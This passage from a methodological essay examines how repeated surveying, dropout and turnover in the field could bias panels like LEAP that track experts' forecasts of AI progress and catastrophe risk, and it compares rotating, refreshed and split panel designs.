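Kim and Binder think the effect is mostly learning. Being asked about inflation makes people notice prices and news reports, so they are better informed the next time they answer. Repeat respondents' forecasts correlated more strongly with the number of *New York Times* articles mentioning inflation (0.55) than new respondents' forecasts did (0.38), which supports this explanation.

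They also consider the alternative, that beliefs stay the same and people get better at expressing them. In this model, a reported inflation forecast is the true belief plus a lognormal error, which is always positive and sometimes very large. Practice shrinks the spread of the errors. If the spread parameter σ falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the average error, e^(σ²/2), falls from 3.1 points to 1.1. Average reported inflation therefore drops by about two points without any change in beliefs.

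This simple version doesn't easily fit another of Kim and Binder's results. The *median* of such an error is 1 whatever σ is, so medians should barely change, but the estimated effect on medians was very close to the effect on means. The simple version also doesn't explain why the gap between new and repeat respondents widens and narrows with economic events. Kim and Binder consider learning more likely but don't rule out reporting error, and both could contribute.

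The reporting-error model matters for surveys of AI risk because small probabilities are easier to overstate than to understate. Someone whose real estimate is 1% can't answer more than one point too low, but can easily answer ten points too high. If practice makes panelists more careful, the mean estimate of catastrophe could fall between the first wave and the second with no change in belief. The median would be less affected by these errors.

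The New York survey's designers argued that month-to-month changes are real because people join and leave at a steady rate, which keeps the mix of experience the same. This holds only if conditioning has a constant effect, and Kim and Binder argue that the effect varies. When the price of oil fell by half between July 2014 and February 2015, new participants' inflation forecasts followed it closely, while repeat participants' forecasts fell by only 0.27 points. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, new respondents expected 11.5% inflation and experienced ones 2.4%.

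In the Michigan survey, repeat respondents' inflation expectations were 0.82 points lower than new respondents' in 1982, when inflation was falling, but 0.37 points higher in 2021, when it was rising.

*What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) concludes that people stop being representative after their first wave and that analysts should not use their later answers. Kim and Binder would keep the panel, because following the same person is valuable, but they advise researchers to check whether results hold separately for newer and longer-serving members.

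### Opinion panels that changed little

Studies of general opinion panels have found much smaller effects. In *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021) tested for conditioning in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, whose members take about two surveys a month. Members who joined in 2014 had completed an average of 58 surveys by October 2020. Pew's staff picked six measures they thought most vulnerable to conditioning, covering party identification, voting, following the news and discussing politics.

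The study included an experiment in which the whole panel answered questions about news and media in November 2019. Pew then randomly chose 1,000 members to get no more surveys on the subject until August 2020, and invited the other 10,855 to six more. That August, both groups and a newly recruited group answered some of the same questions.

Among panel members who had answered less often, 57% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 50% of those who had answered more often. The effect on talking about politics appeared sooner, as 24% of new recruits said they did so often, compared with 18% of existing members in the less-surveyed group. Most comparisons between people who had joined in different years were not significant, including all 20 for party identification. Joining the panel did seem to lead a few people to register to vote.

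Amaya and colleagues concluded that conditioning adds no significant error, but they had decided in advance how to interpret changes in reported political engagement. They treated a rise as harm, because it would mean that the survey had changed people's behaviour, and a fall as probable improvement, because people would be admitting that they follow the news less than they like to claim. The guess that people become more honest is reasonable, but the seven-point difference is a problem for measuring trends either way, because a panel whose habits never changed could appear to be losing interest in politics.

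Other checks also found modest effects. Kim and Binder cite a study of the General Social Survey in which about 12% of selected core questions showed conditioning at the 5% significance level, where chance alone would produce about 5%. NORC's *Panel Conditioning* (2023) argues that a properly curated panel can manage the risk. NORC and Pew both run panels, so they have some interest in this conclusion, although Pew published the data that complicate it.

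As Amaya and colleagues note, the reassuring results come from panels whose topic varies from survey to survey. LEAP's members answer questions about AI every month, so in that respect LEAP is more like the New York survey, but its experts are more like the firm executives, who already knew the subject. By that comparison, conditioning should be small when an engineer forecasts coding benchmarks and larger when she estimates the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity, which she may never have tried to quantify.

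### How LEAP could change its members' answers

The most obvious way answering repeatedly could change the answers is through the time respondents spend forecasting AI. At 44 minutes a survey, the median expert would spend nearly nine hours a year on it, and the median superforecaster, at 90 minutes a survey, would spend about 18. Nine months passed between the two times FRI asked about AI's impact by 2040, but someone who answered every wave had completed six other surveys about AI in between.

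The superforecasters spent about twice as long on each survey as the experts and raised their rating of AI's impact by about twice as much. They probably also knew less about AI at the start. Both differences fit the pattern in the New York survey. But the public, which should have had the most to learn, hardly changed its rating. Perhaps the public hurried through the surveys, or the superforecasters were responding to events the public hadn't followed.

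FRI also asks for written reasons. Explaining a forecast may expose a weak argument and lead someone to revise the forecast, or it may make them feel bound to defend a casual guess in the next wave. Nobody appears to have tested which happens in LEAP. A simple test would be to ask a random half of the panel for numbers only.

Background data can teach people too. The New York Fed asks households to assign probabilities to ranges of inflation, and respondents can infer from the ranges what a sensible answer looks like. Almost a third of first-time respondents had just given a single forecast above 12% or below −12%, but the averages implied by their probabilities were much closer to zero. The probability answers later fell by only about half a percentage point, because much of the learning had happened within the first interview.

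LEAP gives forecasters current figures to start from. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that generative AI assists 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of a research paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the 2% figure but just over four times the 4.1% midpoint. If FRI repeats the question with the newer figure, forecasts might rise for that reason alone. Conditioning is the effect on returning panelists of having seen the old figure. A rise caused by the new figure would be closer to the effect of a wording change, because first-time respondents would see that figure too.

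The accuracy prizes give members a reason to follow AI news between surveys, which probably makes them better forecasters and less like colleagues who aren't offered prizes. When FRI scores a forecast against the panel's later answers, the prizes also give members a reason to study one another's views.

Panelists can easily learn how others answered, because FRI publishes its results. The first-wave figures came out in November 2025, five months before FRI repeated the impact question, so any superforecaster could have read that experts expected more from AI. The gap between the two groups then shrank by about half. Conformity could explain this, but both groups could also have reacted to the same events, with superforecasters changing their answers more because they started with lower expectations. If conformity were important, the spread of answers within each group should also have narrowed,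 which FRI could check with its existing data.

It is unclear whether FRI showed members their 2025 answers when it repeated the question. Seeing them would help people avoid accidental changes, but might also tempt them to stay close to what they said before. About a quarter of the matched respondents moved by more than one level, which would be surprising if most of them could see their earlier answers and wanted to look consistent. FRI needs to keep its practice the same, because if it started showing old answers in 2027, fewer people would probably appear to change their minds.

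### Are practised panelists better or worse?

In the New York survey, people forecast inflation more accurately with practice. Consumers usually expect too much inflation, and they lowered their forecasts as they learned. The average forecast error was 2.0 points smaller at the second interview than at the first, and 4.3 points smaller at the twelfth. Experienced respondents are therefore the better source for anyone who wants the most accurate forecast.

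But a central bank also wants to know what ordinary households expect, since their expectations affect what they buy and what wages they ask for. Those households haven't spent a year answering questions about inflation. In 2014, data from experienced respondents alone would have made it look as if cheap oil hardly affected inflation expectations.

A government that consults LEAP faces the same choice. Members' nine hours of practice a year are an advantage if it wants good forecasts of AI progress, but a source of error if it wants to know whether AI researchers in general are becoming more alarmed. That error grows as members gain experience.

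There is less reason to think that practice improves forecasts of catastrophe than forecasts of inflation. People can look up an official inflation figure, which makes their forecasts more accurate. On extinction risk they can only read other people's arguments, and eight weeks of those did little to change either side's views in FRI's 2023 debate. If a panel's forecasts become more stable and more alike over time, the panelists may have considered the questions more carefully, or they may have got used to one another's numbers. Accuracy on short-range questions would help a little to show which, because a panel that is learning should at least improve on questions whose answers become known.

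### Comparing veterans with new recruits

The standard test for conditioning is to recruit new people, ask them and the existing members the same questions in the same wave, and compare the answers. Both groups have seen the same news, so the passage of time can't explain the difference. But that difference contains more than conditioning:

veterans − recruits = conditioning + effect of dropout + difference in who joined.

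Imagine a panel of 100 researchers whose average estimate of the risk is 10%. Thirty of them, with an average of 4%, get bored and leave. The 70 who remain average

(100 × 10 − 30 × 4) ÷ 70 = 12.6%.

A hundred new recruits from the same field average 10%. An analyst might report that panel membership had made people 2.6 points more worried, even though it had not changed anyone's views.

One remedy is to wait for the next wave and compare returning panelists only with recruits who come back for it. The General Social Survey study compared the 2008 answers of people who took part in 2006 and 2008 with those of people who took part in 2008 and 2010. Both groups had been willing to return, but only the first was answering for a second time in 2008. In the invented panel, if the recruits who later drop out are like the earlier leavers, the remaining recruits also average 12.6%, and the false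 effect disappears. The drawback is that the result for one wave isn't available until after the next.

Weighting the veterans to resemble the original panel is quicker, but it corrects only for traits the analyst has measured. Random assignment, as in Pew's experiment, is better still, because dropout before the experiment affects both groups equally, though dropout during it can still differ if the extra surveys drive people away. However, everyone in Pew's two randomised groups had already taken the first survey, so comparing them can't detect an effect that the first survey produces all at once. To detect that, Pew needed the new recruits, so differences in who joined could again affect the comparison.

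Researchers can't yet run this test well on LEAP, because most of its members joined at about the same time. In the New York survey, they can compare the answers that people with one month's experience and people with twelve give in the same month. If LEAP members' answers rise between 2025 and 2026, the cause could be the year's news or a year of taking surveys, and no regression can separate the two.

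New recruits would solve this in principle, but FRI would need a lot of them. With 200 veterans, 100 recruits and a standard deviation of 1.2 levels on the impact question, the standard error of the gap would be

1.2 × √(1/200 + 1/100) = 0.15.

Even if conditioning had caused the experts' entire rise of 0.20, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

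### A one-off survey that asked LEAP's questions

The nearest thing to a set of new recruits is a separate survey by some of the same researchers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and the end of February 2026. They then put a shorter version of the survey to LEAP in its February wave, and an appendix compares the answers. These are the median probabilities for the slow and rapid scenarios of AI progress by 2030:

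| Group | Slow, one-off survey | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, one-off survey | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39.9% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| AI industry and policy | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected faster progress, possibly because months of thinking about AI had changed their minds. The public's answers were nearly the same in both surveys.

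Karger and colleagues suggest differences in participants and timing as explanations. LEAP recruited leading economists of AI, while the one-off survey also sought specialists in growth and technology and well-known economists of any specialty, including Nobel laureates. People who agree to answer questions about AI every month may also take AI more seriously than people who agree to answer once.

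The superforecasters are a better comparison, because FRI recruited both sets through its own network. At most about a quarter of those in the one-off survey gave the slow scenario less than 30%, compared with more than half of those in LEAP. The two sets answered at most about five months apart.

Even so, conditioning is probably not the main reason for the experts' gap, because LEAP's experts gave similar answers in their first wave, before they had taken any earlier surveys. In that wave, they gave slow progress 28% on average and rapid progress 23%. In the one-off survey, economists and AI professionals both gave slow progress about 38% on average, and gave rapid progress 14% and 16% respectively. The comparison is imperfect because LEAP's first wave asked panelists how they would vote rather than how likely each scenario was, but it suggests that the gap comes more from who joined, or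 from the questions, than from repeated answering.

Conditioning explains the economic forecasts even less well. Repeat respondents in the New York survey became more certain, but LEAP's members gave wider ranges than the people who answered only once. For US economic growth in 2030, the median economist's 10th and 90th percentile forecasts were 1.0% and 4.0% in the one-off survey and 0.6% and 5.0% in LEAP. Practice might teach forecasters to admit more uncertainty, but the public's ranges were wider in LEAP as well. The two surveys also seem to have treated unusable answers differently. The one-off survey's growth figures cover 295 of its 401 members of the public, and LEAP's cover all 706.

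The central growth forecasts were close (2.5% for economists in both surveys), but this is weak evidence that the two groups think alike. Economists in the one-off survey expected 2.0% growth in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, so moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid would raise their forecast by only about 0.13 points.

The published comparison doesn't include a count of people who answered both surveys. Karger and colleagues skipped every third person on one list of authors on the economics of AI because another project was inviting them. If that project was LEAP, this would have limited the overlap. Overlap is more likely among superforecasters, and anyone who answered both surveys would make the two groups look more alike than they are. If some people took the one-off survey in October and LEAP's version in February, identifying them would also allow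 a direct comparison of their two answers. Comparing one-off respondents in October with those in February would then show how much the news alone had changed answers.

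## When is a new sample better, and how can the designs be combined?

Most of LEAP's members joined in 2025, so unless FRI keeps adding newcomers, the panel's answers will gradually stop representing the field's views. How soon that happens depends on how quickly people enter and leave the field.

### How fast the field turns over

In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) traced everyone who posted computer science papers in 2021 or 2025 on arXiv, the main preprint repository.

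| Authors of computer science preprints | Number |
|---|---|
| Posted in both 2021 and 2025 | 68,081 |
| Posted in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 |
| Posted in 2025, first appeared after 2021 | 203,928 |
| Posted in 2025 and before 2021, but not in 2021 | 36,574 |

The number of active authors nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, from about 156,000 to 309,000. Even if a panel recruited from the 2021 authors had kept every member, its sampling frame would have covered only 22% of the authors active in 2025, and 56% of the people in the frame posted nothing that year.

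These figures overstate the turnover among AI researchers. They cover all of computer science, and an author with no preprint in 2025 may have had a slow year or joined a company that publishes little. About three-quarters of authors who first posted between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so many were new to the repository but not to research. But even if a better sampling frame in 2021 had included all the returning authors and half of the new ones, it would still have missed a third of the authors active in 2025.

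Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed a closed group of machine learning researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012. They counted 1,398 as active in 2012, 588 in 2015 and 841 in 2022. Part of the drop between 2012 and 2015 comes from how the group was defined, since it included people who published in 2012 but not those who first published later. A panel's frame similarly leaves out people who enter the field after recruitment closes.

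The people who disappeared were mostly junior and less productive. Among those who stayed, previously successful researchers were slower to take up deep learning when it transformed the field. Bao and colleagues measured research topics, not forecasts, but if people who are slow to change their research are also slow to change their forecasts, a panel that keeps its senior members and loses its junior ones will react to a breakthrough less than the field does.

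### Cost, time and numbers

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, one wave of ESPAI costs about $100,000 in payments to respondents, with about 2,000 people receiving $50 each. The survey takes about 15 minutes, so respondents earn about $200 an hour, close to the $227 an hour that LEAP's median expert earns.

The panel is better value for measuring change. Two hundred LEAP experts cost about $33,000 a wave. Under the earlier assumptions, a repeated cross-section needs about 667 people to measure a change as precisely, which also costs about $33,000 at $50 each. But the panelists answer a questionnaire three times as long. AI Impacts also sends most questions to only 5–50% of its respondents, so it would need twice as many people to match the panel's precision on a question that half of them see.

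The new sample is much better for measuring the level of opinion at one time, because the standard error with 667 people is just over half that with 200. A large sample also has enough people to compare newcomers with veterans, or academics with company staff.

New samples also spread the work across more people. Many people whose views matter most have little time for LEAP's nine hours of surveys a year. NeurIPS (2025) needed 21,921 technical reviewers for its 21,575 submissions, and most of those reviewers presumably write papers too. Some of the company staff who didn't join LEAP might have agreed to a single 15-minute survey, although nobody has tested this.

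However, a larger survey is not necessarily a better one. AI Impacts mentions a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger than its own 2023 wave but had a response rate of 4%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to a random 5% of their addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so Grace and colleagues extended the offer to everyone.

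### New samples drift too

A defender of panels can reply that successive new samples come from different populations. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) counts 407 NeurIPS papers in 2015, the year AI Impacts used for its first sampling frame, and 3,229 in 2023, the year it used for its latest. The average computer science preprint also grew from 2.6 authors in 2010–12 to nearly 4.8 in 2023–25, so NeurIPS authors now probably include more people who made a small contribution to one paper.

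Conferences also change their rules. For 2027, ICLR limits authors to one submission each unless the paper's authors include someone eligible to review in return. If this keeps some newcomers out, the average ICLR author will become more experienced, and a survey of ICLR authors could show a shift in opinion caused by the rule.

Response rates matter for the same reason. ESPAI's response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, as if it had lost a third of its respondents. The mean answer to the general extinction question rose by 2.1 points between those waves. If the missing third would have given answers averaging 6.3 points lower than those of the remaining respondents, their absence alone would explain the whole rise (6.3 ÷ 3 = 2.1).

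Nobody knows whether they would have. In 2023, women replied at 66% of the overall rate and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84%. Gaps like these distort a trend very little if they stay the same from wave to wave. AI Impacts also checked the respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the 2023 figure wasn't the result of worried people being more likely to reply, but it can't rule out a change in who replied afterwards.

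Panels and new samples have different sources of error. If both show about the same change in beliefs, neither a change in the sampling frame nor a change in the panelists is likely to explain it. This is the main reason to run them together.

### Rotating panels

In a rotating panel, each person takes part for a fixed period and is then replaced. The US Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, works this way. Interviewers survey each household for four months in a row, stop for eight months, and then return for another four. Each month's sample has eight groups of households, of which six were also in the sample the month before and four were in it a year before.

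Respondents to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations stay for twelve months in a row. This gives a larger overlap between neighbouring months, about 88%, but nobody who answers in one June is still in the survey the next June. The schedule determines which changes a survey measures well. The table uses the earlier formula for partly overlapping samples, with a correlation of 0.7 between a person's answers.

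| Survey | Overlap after a month | Reduction in standard error | Overlap after a year | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | 75% | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Survey of Consumer Expectations | about 88% | 38% | none | none |

Yearly change in beliefs about AI catastrophe probably matters more than monthly change, so a tracker that rotates its members should bring them back after a break, as the CPS does.

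Rotation also lets researchers change the sampling frame gradually. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began replacing CPS households chosen from the 2010 Census in April 2025, one rotation group a month, and was due to finish in July 2026. The replacement was scheduled to take 16 months because that is how long one group takes to pass through the survey. AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six in a single wave. Phasing in the new venues would have let it compare people from old and new venues several times before relying on the wider frame.

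### Refreshed panels and split panels

A refreshment sample adds new people to an existing panel. Pew added one to its American Trends Panel in 2020.

New recruits can replace panelists who leave or represent people who have entered the field since the panel began, and researchers should keep these two purposes separate. A replacement should be someone similar to the person who left, who was already in the field when the panel began. If FRI replaced every computer scientist who left LEAP with a doctoral student, the panel would stay the same size, but its average would move towards the students' views. Researchers can prevent this by recording when each person entered the field and weighting each group to its actual share of the field.

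The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed the *split panel*, in which researchers keep one fixed panel and draw a separate new sample in every wave. Unlike in a rotating panel, where waves far enough apart have no members in common, every pair of waves overlaps, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which intervals to compare.

The General Social Survey came close to a split panel in 2008, when it included both people from the 2006 survey and a new sample. A split panel works only if everyone gets the same question. The 2019 AI survey by Zhang and colleagues also had returning respondents and a new sample, but the two groups saw different definitions of HLMI.

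### Putting the parts into one estimate

When a survey has both returning and new respondents, analysts can use a *composite estimate*, a weighted average of what this wave's whole sample says and what the returning members imply. For the CPS, the core of the formula is

composite = (1 − K) × estimate from this month's whole sample + K × (last month's composite + change among households interviewed in both months).

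Suppose last month's composite unemployment rate was 5.0%, this month's whole sample gives 5.4%, and unemployment among the returning households rose by 0.1 points. Adding that rise to last month's composite gives 5.1%. With K at 0.5, the new composite is the average of 5.1% and 5.4%, or 5.25%. Some of the jump to 5.4% was probably due to chance in which new households entered the sample, and the formula removes half of the gap between the two estimates. Another term, with a constant A, adjusts for the difference between incoming and returning households. *Optimal AK composite estimators in current population survey* (2017) is about choosing A and K.

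McIllece (2022), in *Optimizing the Current Population Survey Composite Estimator*, reports large gains in precision for figures that change little from month to month, such as total employment, but also a persistent bias, partly because people answer differently depending on how long they have been in the survey. Erkens (2017) adds that the effects of time in the sample change, so a single correction will not work indefinitely.

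The formula has a worse problem when applied to AI researchers, because it treats the change among returning members as the change in the whole population. Few households appear or disappear in a month, but over a year newcomers might make up a fifth of the field. Estimating returning members and newcomers separately is safer, as in the tracker below.

### A tracker for beliefs about catastrophe

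Suppose researchers recruit 300 panelists and 100 one-time respondents from the same frame and ask both groups for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Each year they survey the same 300 panelists again and draw 100 new one-time respondents. They convert the answers to a ten-level scale. The top level is 100%, and the probability falls by a factor of ten every two levels down (100%, 32%, 10%, 3.2%, 1% and so on). A doubling, such as from 5% to 10%, is a rise of 0.6 levels.

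Assume that answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 levels. This is the figure used earlier for LEAP's impact question, and the true spread for catastrophe could well be larger. The standard error of the gap between the panelists and the new respondents is

1.2 × √(1/300 + 1/100) = 0.14.

A real gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.39 levels, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. If the panelists' typical answer were 5%, the typical answer among new respondents would have to be about 8%. Smaller gaps would often go undetected.

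The new sample, with only 100 respondents, is the main limit on how small a gap can be detected. Doubling the panel to 600 would lower the detectable gap only to 0.36, while doubling the new sample to 200 would lower it to 0.31. Losing a third of the panel would raise it only to 0.41.

The panel is much better at measuring change among its own members. If everyone stays and the correlation between answers is 0.7, it can detect a change of 0.15 levels, such as a rise from 5% to about 6%. The new respondents can be compared with all 400 people from the first wave, since everyone was new then, but the smallest change this comparison can detect is 0.38 levels. A rise of 0.2 levels would therefore probably show up in the panel and not in the new samples, which wouldn't mean that the results conflict.

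To estimate what the field thinks now, the researchers combine the two parts by experience. Say that in the second wave 20 of the 100 new respondents entered the field after the first wave. The other 80 belong with the 300 panelists, making 380 experienced people. If those 380 average 6.2 and the 20 newcomers average 7.0, the composite is

0.8 × 6.2 + 0.2 × 7.0 = 6.36.

The composite's standard error is 0.073, compared with 0.12 for the new sample alone, so it is as precise as a new sample of about 270 people. But the panelists' answers get 63% of the weight. If a year of surveys had made the panelists 0.3 levels more worried, the composite would be 0.19 too high. The researchers should publish the estimate from the new sample alone next to the composite.

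### What the tracker can answer after two, three and five waves

The next table shows the smallest gap that the tracker has an 80% chance of detecting, using all the waves after the first. It assumes that newcomers make up 20%, 35%, 50% and 65% of new respondents in waves two to five. Their share after four years would then be about two-thirds, as it was among the preprint authors.

| Gap | After two waves | After three waves | After five waves |
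|---|---|---|---|
| Panelists and new respondents | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Newcomers and experienced people, among new respondents | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

After two waves, the researchers can report how many panelists raised or lowered their estimates, the average change across the panel, and whether the field as a whole has changed a great deal. They can't yet tell how much of the change in individual answers is measurement error. If panelists and new respondents differ, the gap could come from panelists having answered the questions before, from dropout, or from people entering the field.

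With a third wave, researchers can separate measurement error from real change and check whether people who left the panel had been changing their minds differently from those who stayed.

With five waves, an analyst can detect a moderate difference between newcomers and experienced researchers, and so estimate how much of a trend comes from turnover. The analyst can also test the Markov assumption, because five waves give ten correlations for five unknowns. Three waves give only three correlations for three unknowns, so the model always fits and the assumption can't be tested. If people react to an alarming incident and then gradually return to their earlier views, the model should fail to fit the five-wave correlations.

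However, five annual waves take four years, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Publication adds further delay. Portfolio notes that the December 2024 ESPAI answers were more than 18 months old when they came out. One compromise is to question the panel every three months and draw new respondents once a year. The third panel wave would then come after six months, but panelists would more easily remember and repeat their last answer.

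### Asking people what they used to think

Asking new respondents for their current estimate and what it was a year ago would be a much cheaper way to measure individual changes without a panel, but people may not remember their past opinions accurately. ESPAI already has one question that looks back, on whether progress in the respondent's area was faster in the second half of their time there (most said it was). But that question is about events, which people remember better than their own opinions.

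The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For outcomes they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The political scientist Gregory Markus found something similar for opinions. In 1982, members of a long-running American panel tried to recall their political views of 1973, and their recollections leaned heavily towards their current views.

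Both results suggest that AI researchers would understate how much their views have changed. Someone who thought in 2022 that capable chatbots were decades away may now sincerely remember expecting them. A person who likes to tell the story of how they changed their mind could instead overstate the change.

Suppose recollections move a fraction λ of the way from the old answer to the current one. Then

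recalled change = (1 − λ) × real change.

Researchers can estimate λ from the tracker's panel but not from a new sample, because they have old answers only for the panelists. If panelists whose estimates rose by 0.5 levels recall a rise of only 0.3, λ is 0.4. A recalled rise of 0.24 levels among new respondents would then correspond to a real rise of about 0.4 levels.

This correction is rough because panelists, who once wrote down an estimate and explained it, may remember their earlier views better than people who never gave one. A doctoral student who has just entered the field may not have had a view to remember. Recall questions are probably good enough for finding out whether someone has become more or less worried, but they are a poor substitute for an answer recorded at the time.
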